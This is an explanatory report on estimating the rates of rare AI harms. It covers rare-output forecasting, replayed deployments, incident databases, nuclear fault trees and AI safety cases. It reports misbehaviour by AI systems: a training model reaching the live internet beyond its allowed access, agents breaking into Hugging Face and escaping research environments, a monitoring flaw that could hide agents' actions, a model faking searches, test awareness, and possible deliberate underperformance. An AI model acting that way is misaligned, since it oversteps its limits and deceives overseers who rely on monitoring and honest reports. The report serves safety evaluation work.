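Testers can get more from a clean record by measuring how close each trial came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the fact that a language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same query. A query that produces a refusal today might produce dangerous instructions once in 100,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call this the query's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

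1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set, even if no query has actually produced the behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line in this region.
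4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's elicitation probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this probability is 1 in a million for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 100,000 for the worst in 1,000, which makes the factor 1.2. The forecast is then about 1 in 3,000 for the worst query in 100,000 and about 2% for the worst in a billion. A model that looked almost perfectly safe in testing would therefore receive, in wide use, a query far more likely to elicit the dangerous answer than any it was tested on.

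Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could forecast from a few hundred queries and check the forecast against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of model and sample size, 72% of forecasts were that close.

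The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. The average error across all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors were between two tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. That is an improvement for safety purposes, because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

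The main experiments also simplified the behaviour. Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, though a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

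Jones and colleagues also found that a model can pose a high risk across many queries even when no single query is very risky. If a million people each send a query with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a dangerous answer.

### Cheaper ways to sample rare outputs

Several methods published in 2026 make elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe twin that gives harmful answers often, collect answers from the twin, and then correct for the alteration:

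Estimated risk = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability of the answer from the original ÷ probability from the twin]

Suppose the twin gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's risk is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who took 500 answers from the twin would get about 250 harmful ones, while 500 answers from the original would probably include none.

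The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and 500 answers were enough for risks of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling also showed that testing each request only once can be misleading. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took only the model's most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one, but 74% did so at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

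Small changes of wording had large effects. With the model Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had a risk of about 1 in a million, while the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a risk of 19%, about 200,000 times higher. A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues show that estimates for a varied set of prompts can predict the worst case among similar prompts, but with risks this variable, a few hundred test prompts may not be representative.

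The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. The check against ordinary sampling is also uninformative for very small risks. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm or refute.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe twin. They pause the original model partway through its answers, copy the partial answers that look likely to turn harmful, and drop some of the others. Each partial answer they keep carries a weight that corrects for the copying and dropping. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look risky, and the tester replaces them with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02. If 10 of the copies end in a harmful answer, they add 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004 to the estimate. Liu and colleagues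 say that ordinary sampling may need about a million answers to measure a risk of 1 in 100,000. Their own estimates are correct on average even when the tester guesses poorly which partial answers will turn harmful, though poor guesses make any single estimate noisier.

A tester who can see only a model's answers can also estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more common ones, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The tester might find the 10% of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations on them, find the most extreme 10% of those, and continue. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce wastefully long answers. But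 they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution based on another model's vocabulary, and say that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting rates in real use.

Much of this research is still at an early stage. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from physics to measure how often a tiny story-writing model produces text that is hard to read. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models with only one to four layers. In this range, methods that search for prompts that trigger the event often find none and return an estimate of zero, so the tester still has no observed failure to work from. Another method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu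 found that their own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad, but the method that overestimates could do better when missing a danger was much worse than a false alarm, as is most clearly the case for a catastrophe.

### Replaying real conversations

All of these methods need a set of prompts, and their results apply only to use that resembles those prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has begun to test models before release on prompts taken from real use. The researchers remove identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations,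 so anyone with access to both sets of results can check how well the first predicted the second.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When a kind of disallowed content, such as sexual material, became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

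Predicting the actual rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose results the researchers had not seen, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favoured that assumption. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds that had changed substantially. Developers mainly need warning of changes, so the simulation is more useful than the overall comparison suggests.

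The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. Engineers can fix some of them, but the result illustrates the doubt about test set-ups that Littlewood and Strigini describe.

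Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. On this measure and two related ones, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

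Outsiders can get part of the benefit by using public data. Repeating the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to tell common failures from rare ones.

If failures are very rare, a simulation may contain none, and the zero-failure bound applies again. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If it contains none, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which would combine their method with the ones above.

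### New conditions, attackers and single events

These forecasts all assume that future use will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when the two differ. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations that people had with an older model, and warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. If a new model gains the ability to move money or run a laboratory robot, the old conversations won't include situations where it could misuse that ability. The number of relevant trials, n, is then zero, so 3 ÷ n gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

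A failure rate measured on typical use doesn't apply to attackers, who look for the worst prompt and then repeat it. Five attempts at the xenophobia request would have had about a 5 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4 with the original wording, and a 65% chance with the worst rewording. Attackers also adjust to each new defence, so a rate measured before a release may not hold for long afterwards. If people hired to attack a model fail to break it, that result depends on their skill and how much time they had.

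Finally, these methods count outputs, but many of the harms that funders care about are not outputs. A model may give out dangerous instructions thousands of times before anyone manages to use them, or a single answer may be enough. Estimating the rate of harm from the rate of dangerous answers requires evidence about what people do with them, such as the laboratory trials of uplift. A loss of control over an AI system might not have a useful rate per query, because it could depend on one decision by one system with an opportunity that no test had offered. Copies of a model also share the same faults, so a billion good answers from a billion copies are not a billion independent trials of how the model would act when it had that opportunity.

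## Incidents, near misses and rare disasters in other fields

A loss of control over an AI system may never show up in a count of dangerous answers, but some of the steps towards it can happen without the rest. For example, a model might get out of the environment meant to contain it and do no damage before engineers shut it down. A near miss like this is direct evidence that the early links in the causal chain can occur. To get from near misses to a rate for the target harm, an evaluator also needs the chance that the remaining links would follow:

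Rate of harm = rate of events that get this far × probability of the remaining links, given that they do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models escape containment four times a year. If one escape in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, we should expect a catastrophe every 250 years on average. If one in a million would, the average wait is 250,000 years. We cannot learn which fraction is right by counting escapes more carefully.

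Near misses improve the estimate of how often harm will occur only when something else, such as an experiment or an engineering analysis, provides the last factor, the probability that a near miss leads to harm. Suppose that factor is instead estimated from n near misses in T years, none of which led to harm. The zero-failure bound puts the share that would lead to harm at no more than about 3 ÷ n. Multiplying this by the rate of near misses, n ÷ T, gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ T harms a year, which doesn't depend on n. A year with 80 harmless near misses and a year with 800 both give a limit of about three harms a year. Someone who kept no record of near misses and knew only that no harm had occurred that year would get the same limit.

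Incidents and near misses can greatly change our estimates of the early links in the chain of events leading to a disaster. If one forecaster gave a containment breach a 1% chance this year and another gave it 50%, a single breach favours the second forecast by 50 to 1. The two may still disagree about whether a breach would lead to anything worse.

### What AI incident databases contain

The largest public collection of such events is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that indexed more than 1,200 harms and near misses between November 2020 and October 2025. Hoffmann (2025) analysed it in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. From an earlier review of more than 200 incidents, Hoffmann identified six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: a developer builds a harmful system, a user misuses a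 harmless one, or an attacker subverts it. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of the people supervising it, and "integration harm", in which a system works as designed but causes harm where it is installed.

Hoffmann then checked the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI errors contributed to 89 of them, by far the largest group. In another 48, there was too little information to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. Safeguards against misuse might have stopped all 48 of these incidents or none of them, which matters to anyone paying for such safeguards.

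The random sample represents the database fairly, but the database is a poor guide to harm in the world because it relies on journalists, who prefer striking events and topics that people are already arguing about. Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm for this reason. One example of such harm comes from ShotSpotter, a gunfire-detection system that Chicago's police began using in 2016. A later evaluation found that it had doubled the number of gunfire dispatches to about 70 a day, so officers reached emergency callers more slowly. No single late arrival would have looked like an AI incident, and the harm became visible only when evaluators compared response times before and after the system was introduced.

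Reporting bias also makes trends hard to interpret. The database gained 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, but that could reflect more harm per use, more use, or more reporters covering AI. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. The incidents show that simple systems can cause harm, but they can't establish how risk varies with capability, because nobody has counted how many systems of each kind are in use, and simple ones have been in use for much longer. Even if Hoffmann is right, we could infer little about catastrophes that only a very capable model could cause.

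Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reports that include details of the AI system involved. These would help with common harms, where evaluators mostly need a count of cases. For a harm that has never happened, better reports would mostly improve the estimate of the first factor in the formula.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

A well-documented near miss happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. A research model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it gained limited access to the live internet and consulted an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian news report, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically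 and were confused when it didn't. It ended about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI's argument that the training was safe relied on two assumptions, which IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes from the company's report: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect this breach, but detected breaches can't show that it would detect every breach, because any it missed would not be in the record. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. It reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

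The incident also showed that two existing measures were insufficient. The training process correctly penalised the behaviour, but the model did it anyway. The September breach also happened despite OpenAI having tightened its research environments after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI said this earlier work was expensive and delayed its research.

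OpenAI stopped the run, abandoned that model, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit.

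OpenAI afterwards added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the September access, and now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. It also built a central control that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, stops a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This time isn't directly comparable with the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September, because the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, whereas much of the September delay may have passed before anyone realised that an order was necessary.

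These are real outcomes, and a funder rarely sees a link in the causal chain change so quickly. But they don't show how much risk OpenAI removed. The value of preventing a breach depends on how often a breach would lead to a model pursuing something dangerous, staying undetected and succeeding. This incident provides no estimate of that rate, because the model was looking up an answer for an assigned task.

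The number of flaws repaired also doesn't show how many are left. To estimate that, software testers have borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another independently finds 10, and 5 are on both lists. Half of the second team's flaws were also found by the first team, which suggests that the first team found about half of all flaws. The total would then be around 40, of which 15 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since a flaw that is easy for one team to find is usually easy for the other. Agents also improve, and OpenAI concedes that future models may find gaps that current ones miss.

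Outsiders have so far had to take much of this on trust. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they found. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators for deeper access to its models and monitoring systems. It also reports a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the allegation is right, breaches are more common than the two famous cases suggest, but an evaluator would still need to know what the 80 incidents could have led to.

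### Fault trees and reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the rate of a disaster before one had occurred at a commercial plant, and they did it by calculating the remaining links. A fault tree starts from the accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backwards to the combinations of component failures and human errors that could produce it. Two kinds of junction connect them. At an AND junction, every failure must happen, so the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. At an OR junction, any one is enough:

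P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

An event tree runs in the other direction, from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safety system in turn.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. The core overheats only if both fail. If the failures are independent, that happens in 1 power cut in 10,000, so the core should overheat once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that in 1 power cut in 1,000, a flood disables both generators. The yearly rate becomes 0.1 × (0.0001 + 0.001) = 0.00011, or once in about 9,000 years. This shared cause makes the accident 11 times as likely, and an analyst who didn't think of floods couldn't see this in the records of individual generators.

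The first large application of these methods was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its best estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year), and its upper bound was about one per 3,300. The world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and the best estimate implies 0.7 core melts over that period.

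The actual number of accidents depends on which ones are included. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counts only the worst, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima. It leaves out Three Mile Island, where about half of an American reactor's core melted in 1979 but little radiation escaped. *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014) lists eleven, including partial melts at early and experimental reactors. The table applies each count to the same 14,500 reactor-years.

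| What is counted | Core melts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, best estimate | 0.7 expected | 1 in 20,000 |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, upper bound | 4.4 expected | 1 in 3,300 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors | 4 | 1 in 3,600 |
| The same, with Three Mile Island | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
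| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |

If the best estimate were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 4%. Counting each melted reactor separately gives five, and the chance of five or more would be about 0.1%. But that calculation treats the Fukushima reactors as independent, even though one tsunami disabled all three. The upper bound is consistent with any count from three to five, but not with eleven, which would have a probability of about 0.5%.

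Defenders of the study can fairly object that it analysed two American designs. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no equivalent in the United States, and several of the eleven were prototypes. American power reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's predicted rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 22%, so the American record alone doesn't refute the study. But Raju argues in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the worldwide record rules out the industry's calculated rates with very high confidence, even allowing for differences in safety between regions and periods. The industry's newer calculated rates are mostly lower than the 1975 figure for comparable plants, which makes them harder to reconcile with the record.

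The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which was probably too low by a factor of about four to seven on the narrower counts. Expert reviewers warned in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. It was better at identifying which failures mattered. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that more of the risk came from small leaks and operators' mistakes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, leaking coolant, and the operators misread what was happening. A funder choosing between safeguards could have used the study's ranking of failures without trusting its estimate of the overall rate.

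Fault trees also supply what near misses lack. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, took 169 events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and used models of the plants to estimate how likely each had been to go on to damage the core. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years gives a rate:

Estimated rate = sum of P(core damage | each event) ÷ reactor-years

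They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s best estimate. Most of their estimate came from a few events, including Three Mile Island, to which they assigned a probability of 1. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. Even at the lower rate, about seven severe core accidents would be expected in that time, but there have been none.

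The near-miss estimate may have been too high, or it may have been right and the reforms after Three Mile Island, which changed operators' training and control rooms, cut the risk by a large factor. The absence of accidents fits both explanations, so even in an industry with decades of records it is hard to tell how much a safety programme achieved. The regulator still analyses near misses this way. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, and the regulator put the chance that this would have led to core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

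### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested a widely used measure of pandemic preparedness within months of its publication. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security released the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index, which ranked the United States first, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms, and wider political and economic risks.

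| Country | Score (rank) in 2019 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 (1st) | More than 1,000 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 (2nd) | More than 1,000 |
| South Korea | 70.2 (9th) | About 18 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 (35th) | About 5 |
| Vietnam | 49.1 (50th) | Fewer than 1 |

These five countries are a selection that makes the index look bad, but the results of broader comparisons were not much better. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues compared rich countries in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses among Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development countries* (2020), and reached the conclusion in their title. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators studied 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for age and other factors,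 they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

Reported COVID-19 deaths make a high score on the Global Health Security Index look harmful, for two reasons. Poor countries tend to score badly, but they also test less and record fewer of their deaths, so their outbreaks look milder than they were. Their populations are also younger, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for the old. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) corrected for both by estimating excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and comparing each country with what its age structure would predict. After these corrections, countries with higher scores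 had lower mortality across the 183 studied.

That result deserves some weight, since any evaluator should want those corrections. But it disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Several of the researchers had also worked on the index. A reasonable reading is that the index measured something useful about countries in general, but was little help in distinguishing between well-resourced countries.

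Its creators also point out that they scored capacities but could not score whether leaders would use them, which is a serious limitation for a funder. A country can have laboratories and a written plan and still respond late, just as OpenAI had an automatic stop that didn't work when staff expected it to. Anyone who grades AI developers on their published safety policies should expect a similar gap between the grade and what happens in an emergency.

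### Borrowing these methods for AI

The *Reactor Safety Study* broke a complex disaster into smaller events that analysts could study separately. At a 2026 workshop, 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed whether comparable models could work for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the workshop and cites this approach as an inspiration. In the AI versions, a modeller might write out the steps of a cyberattack and estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each one.

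Jackson and colleagues think the analogy with nuclear power breaks down at the first stage. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail because they know its components and operating limits, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, and its errors can be hard to recognise. The reactor record suggests that this difference is one of degree, since engineers with a complete list of parts still gave too little weight to the risk of a tsunami. Workshop participants similarly warned that many current AI risk models include only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals are lower bounds. A lower bound can help a funder compare safeguards, but a regulator can't use it to certify that a system is safe enough.

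Most AI risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, which is a weakness because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modelling these connections is difficult because the number of pairs that might be related grows from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten, and hardly any evidence exists for each pair. Participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile with data this poor, because the result could look accurate while remaining sensitive to guesses.

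Participants also expected the threat to keep changing, because attackers and defenders adapt to each other in a way that mechanical parts such as valves do not. A fault tree for an AI-assisted attack could therefore be out of date within months, and participants worried that the people who build and update such models have too few resources to keep up.

AI risk modelling compares least favourably with older fields on validation. Insurers can check flood models against records of floods, but AI modellers have no catastrophes to check against, and their near misses are poorly documented. In cybersecurity, sources disagree widely about how much damage past attacks did. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its assumption about one step with the result of an uplift trial. Participants also favoured building several models with different structures.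 If the models give different estimates of expected damage but rank the same safeguard first, a funder can act on that ranking. The shared ranking is weaker evidence, however, if all the modellers consulted the same experts or left out the same hazard.

Participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of near-miss reporting. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects the reports because companies were reluctant to give them directly to their regulator. A similar body for AI could learn of breaches that a developer would prefer not to publicise, though participants noted that developers may still withhold reports unless they have some legal protection.

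### Extinction leaves no observers

Every record considered so far has people left to read it. Human extinction would leave none, so survivors necessarily see a history without it. Some philosophers infer that humanity's clean record is weak evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow", in *Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks*. Let P be the chance that a certain catastrophe happened in our past, and Q the chance that observers like us would exist afterwards if it did. Among histories that contain observers, the share that include the catastrophe is:

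P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is about 9%, so observers who took their own history as typical would think the catastrophe 5.5 times less likely than it was. As Q falls to zero, so does the share, whatever the value of P. A catastrophe's absence from the record therefore seems to be weaker evidence about its probability when the catastrophe is deadlier.

One response to survivorship bias is to look for evidence that it can't distort. Tegmark and Bostrom did this for cosmic disasters that would destroy whole planets in *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (2005). If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. Earth formed relatively late, and from its age they calculated that these disasters strike less than about once every billion years.

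In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction. If that risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%, and at 1 in 14,000 it would be less than one in a million. They argue that survivorship bias is unlikely to change these limits much. Their estimates are also consistent with how long other mammal species last, which is a helpful comparison because we could observe the extinction of another mammal. They add that the limits don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced.

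*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) gives a more fundamental reply, arguing that there is no bias to correct. Suppose the world has survived ten nuclear crises, and that each had either a 5% or a 50% chance of ending in extinction. The chance of surviving all ten is 60% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so survival favours the lower risk by about 600 to 1. A believer in the shadow objects that anyone able to do this calculation must have survived, so they were certain to observe survival and it favours neither risk. But someone who was alive before the first crisis and believed the 50% figure would have expected to die, so finding themselves alive after the tenth is evidence against that figure. The philosopher John Leslie made the point with a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner would not be alive to wonder about it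 otherwise, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

The reply is persuasive for dangers that arose when people already existed, including nuclear weapons and AI. It is less decisive for the distant past, where philosophers disagree about whether our existence counts as evidence or should be taken as given. The shadow also weakens quickly as disasters get smaller. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of observers alive, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence.

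The dispute makes little practical difference yet for extinction by AI, since a few years of survival are weak evidence. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, the four years since ChatGPT appeared favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 10% by only 1.5 to 1.

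## Safety cases written by AI developers

A company about to release an AI model can't wait decades to see whether it causes harm. It has to decide using test results, knowledge of its own controls, expert opinion and perhaps a few incidents. A safety case is a written argument that this evidence shows the model is safe enough to use, and it has to cover even the links in the causal chain that are hardest to observe.

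### How the argument fits together

A safety case has a top-level claim about one system in one setting. The author divides this claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to draft patients' take-home letters. The top-level claim is that the letters will not seriously harm anyone over the next year. One sub-claim is that the model rarely writes a wrong dose, and another is that the hospital's pharmacists catch the wrong doses it does write. The hospital's evidence about the pharmacists is a trial in which they caught 98 of 100 planted errors.

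The author must also say why the trial supports the claim. Here, the reasons are that planted errors resemble real ones and that pharmacists are as alert on an ordinary day as they were in the trial. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine one of these reasons if true, such as that the pharmacists knew someone had planted errors. A general worry that pharmacists are unreliable would be too vague to check. The hospital could respond to a defeater by repeating the trial unannounced, narrowing its claim, or accepting the remaining doubt and explaining why.

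Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to advanced AI. In their version, a developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. They describe four types of argument:

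- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the model could not cause one with the existing safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability and move down the list as models become more capable.

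Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. OpenAI introduced them in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before its staff can use a model outside research, and another before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in August that its safety rules were outdated. Under those rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommended safeguards, top management approved or rejected the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. If the same people judge the new safety cases, OpenAI will be evaluating its own case for safety.

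### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini had the right aims, which would have been harder. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm even with the wrong ones. The argument has two branches:

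1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, including how people use and oversee it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported its claim about stealth by comparing the model to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that Gemini lacked these abilities.

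DeepMind's conclusion holds if Gemini lacks either the stealth or the awareness, so DeepMind could be wrong about one and still reach the right conclusion. This gives less protection if the two judgements could fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind is 90% sure of each judgement. If the errors are independent, the chance that both judgements are wrong is 1%. But DeepMind used the same kind of test for both, so a shared flaw, such as a failure to bring out the model's full ability, could make both wrong. If there is a 5% chance that this has happened, and DeepMind is still 90% sure of each judgement, the overall chance that both are wrong rises to about 5.3%.

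DeepMind listed many of the defeaters itself. The tests might be too hard or too specific, and Gemini might have done badly because researchers failed to draw out its abilities or because it deliberately underperformed. Few people had taken the tests for comparison, so DeepMind advised taking the human results with "a pinch of salt", and it called some pass marks "somewhat arbitrary". It also saw weaknesses in comparing an AI model with an employee. The model can act faster, has more opportunities to cause harm, and might write code that reviewers can't follow. Companies might also supervise it less closely to save money.

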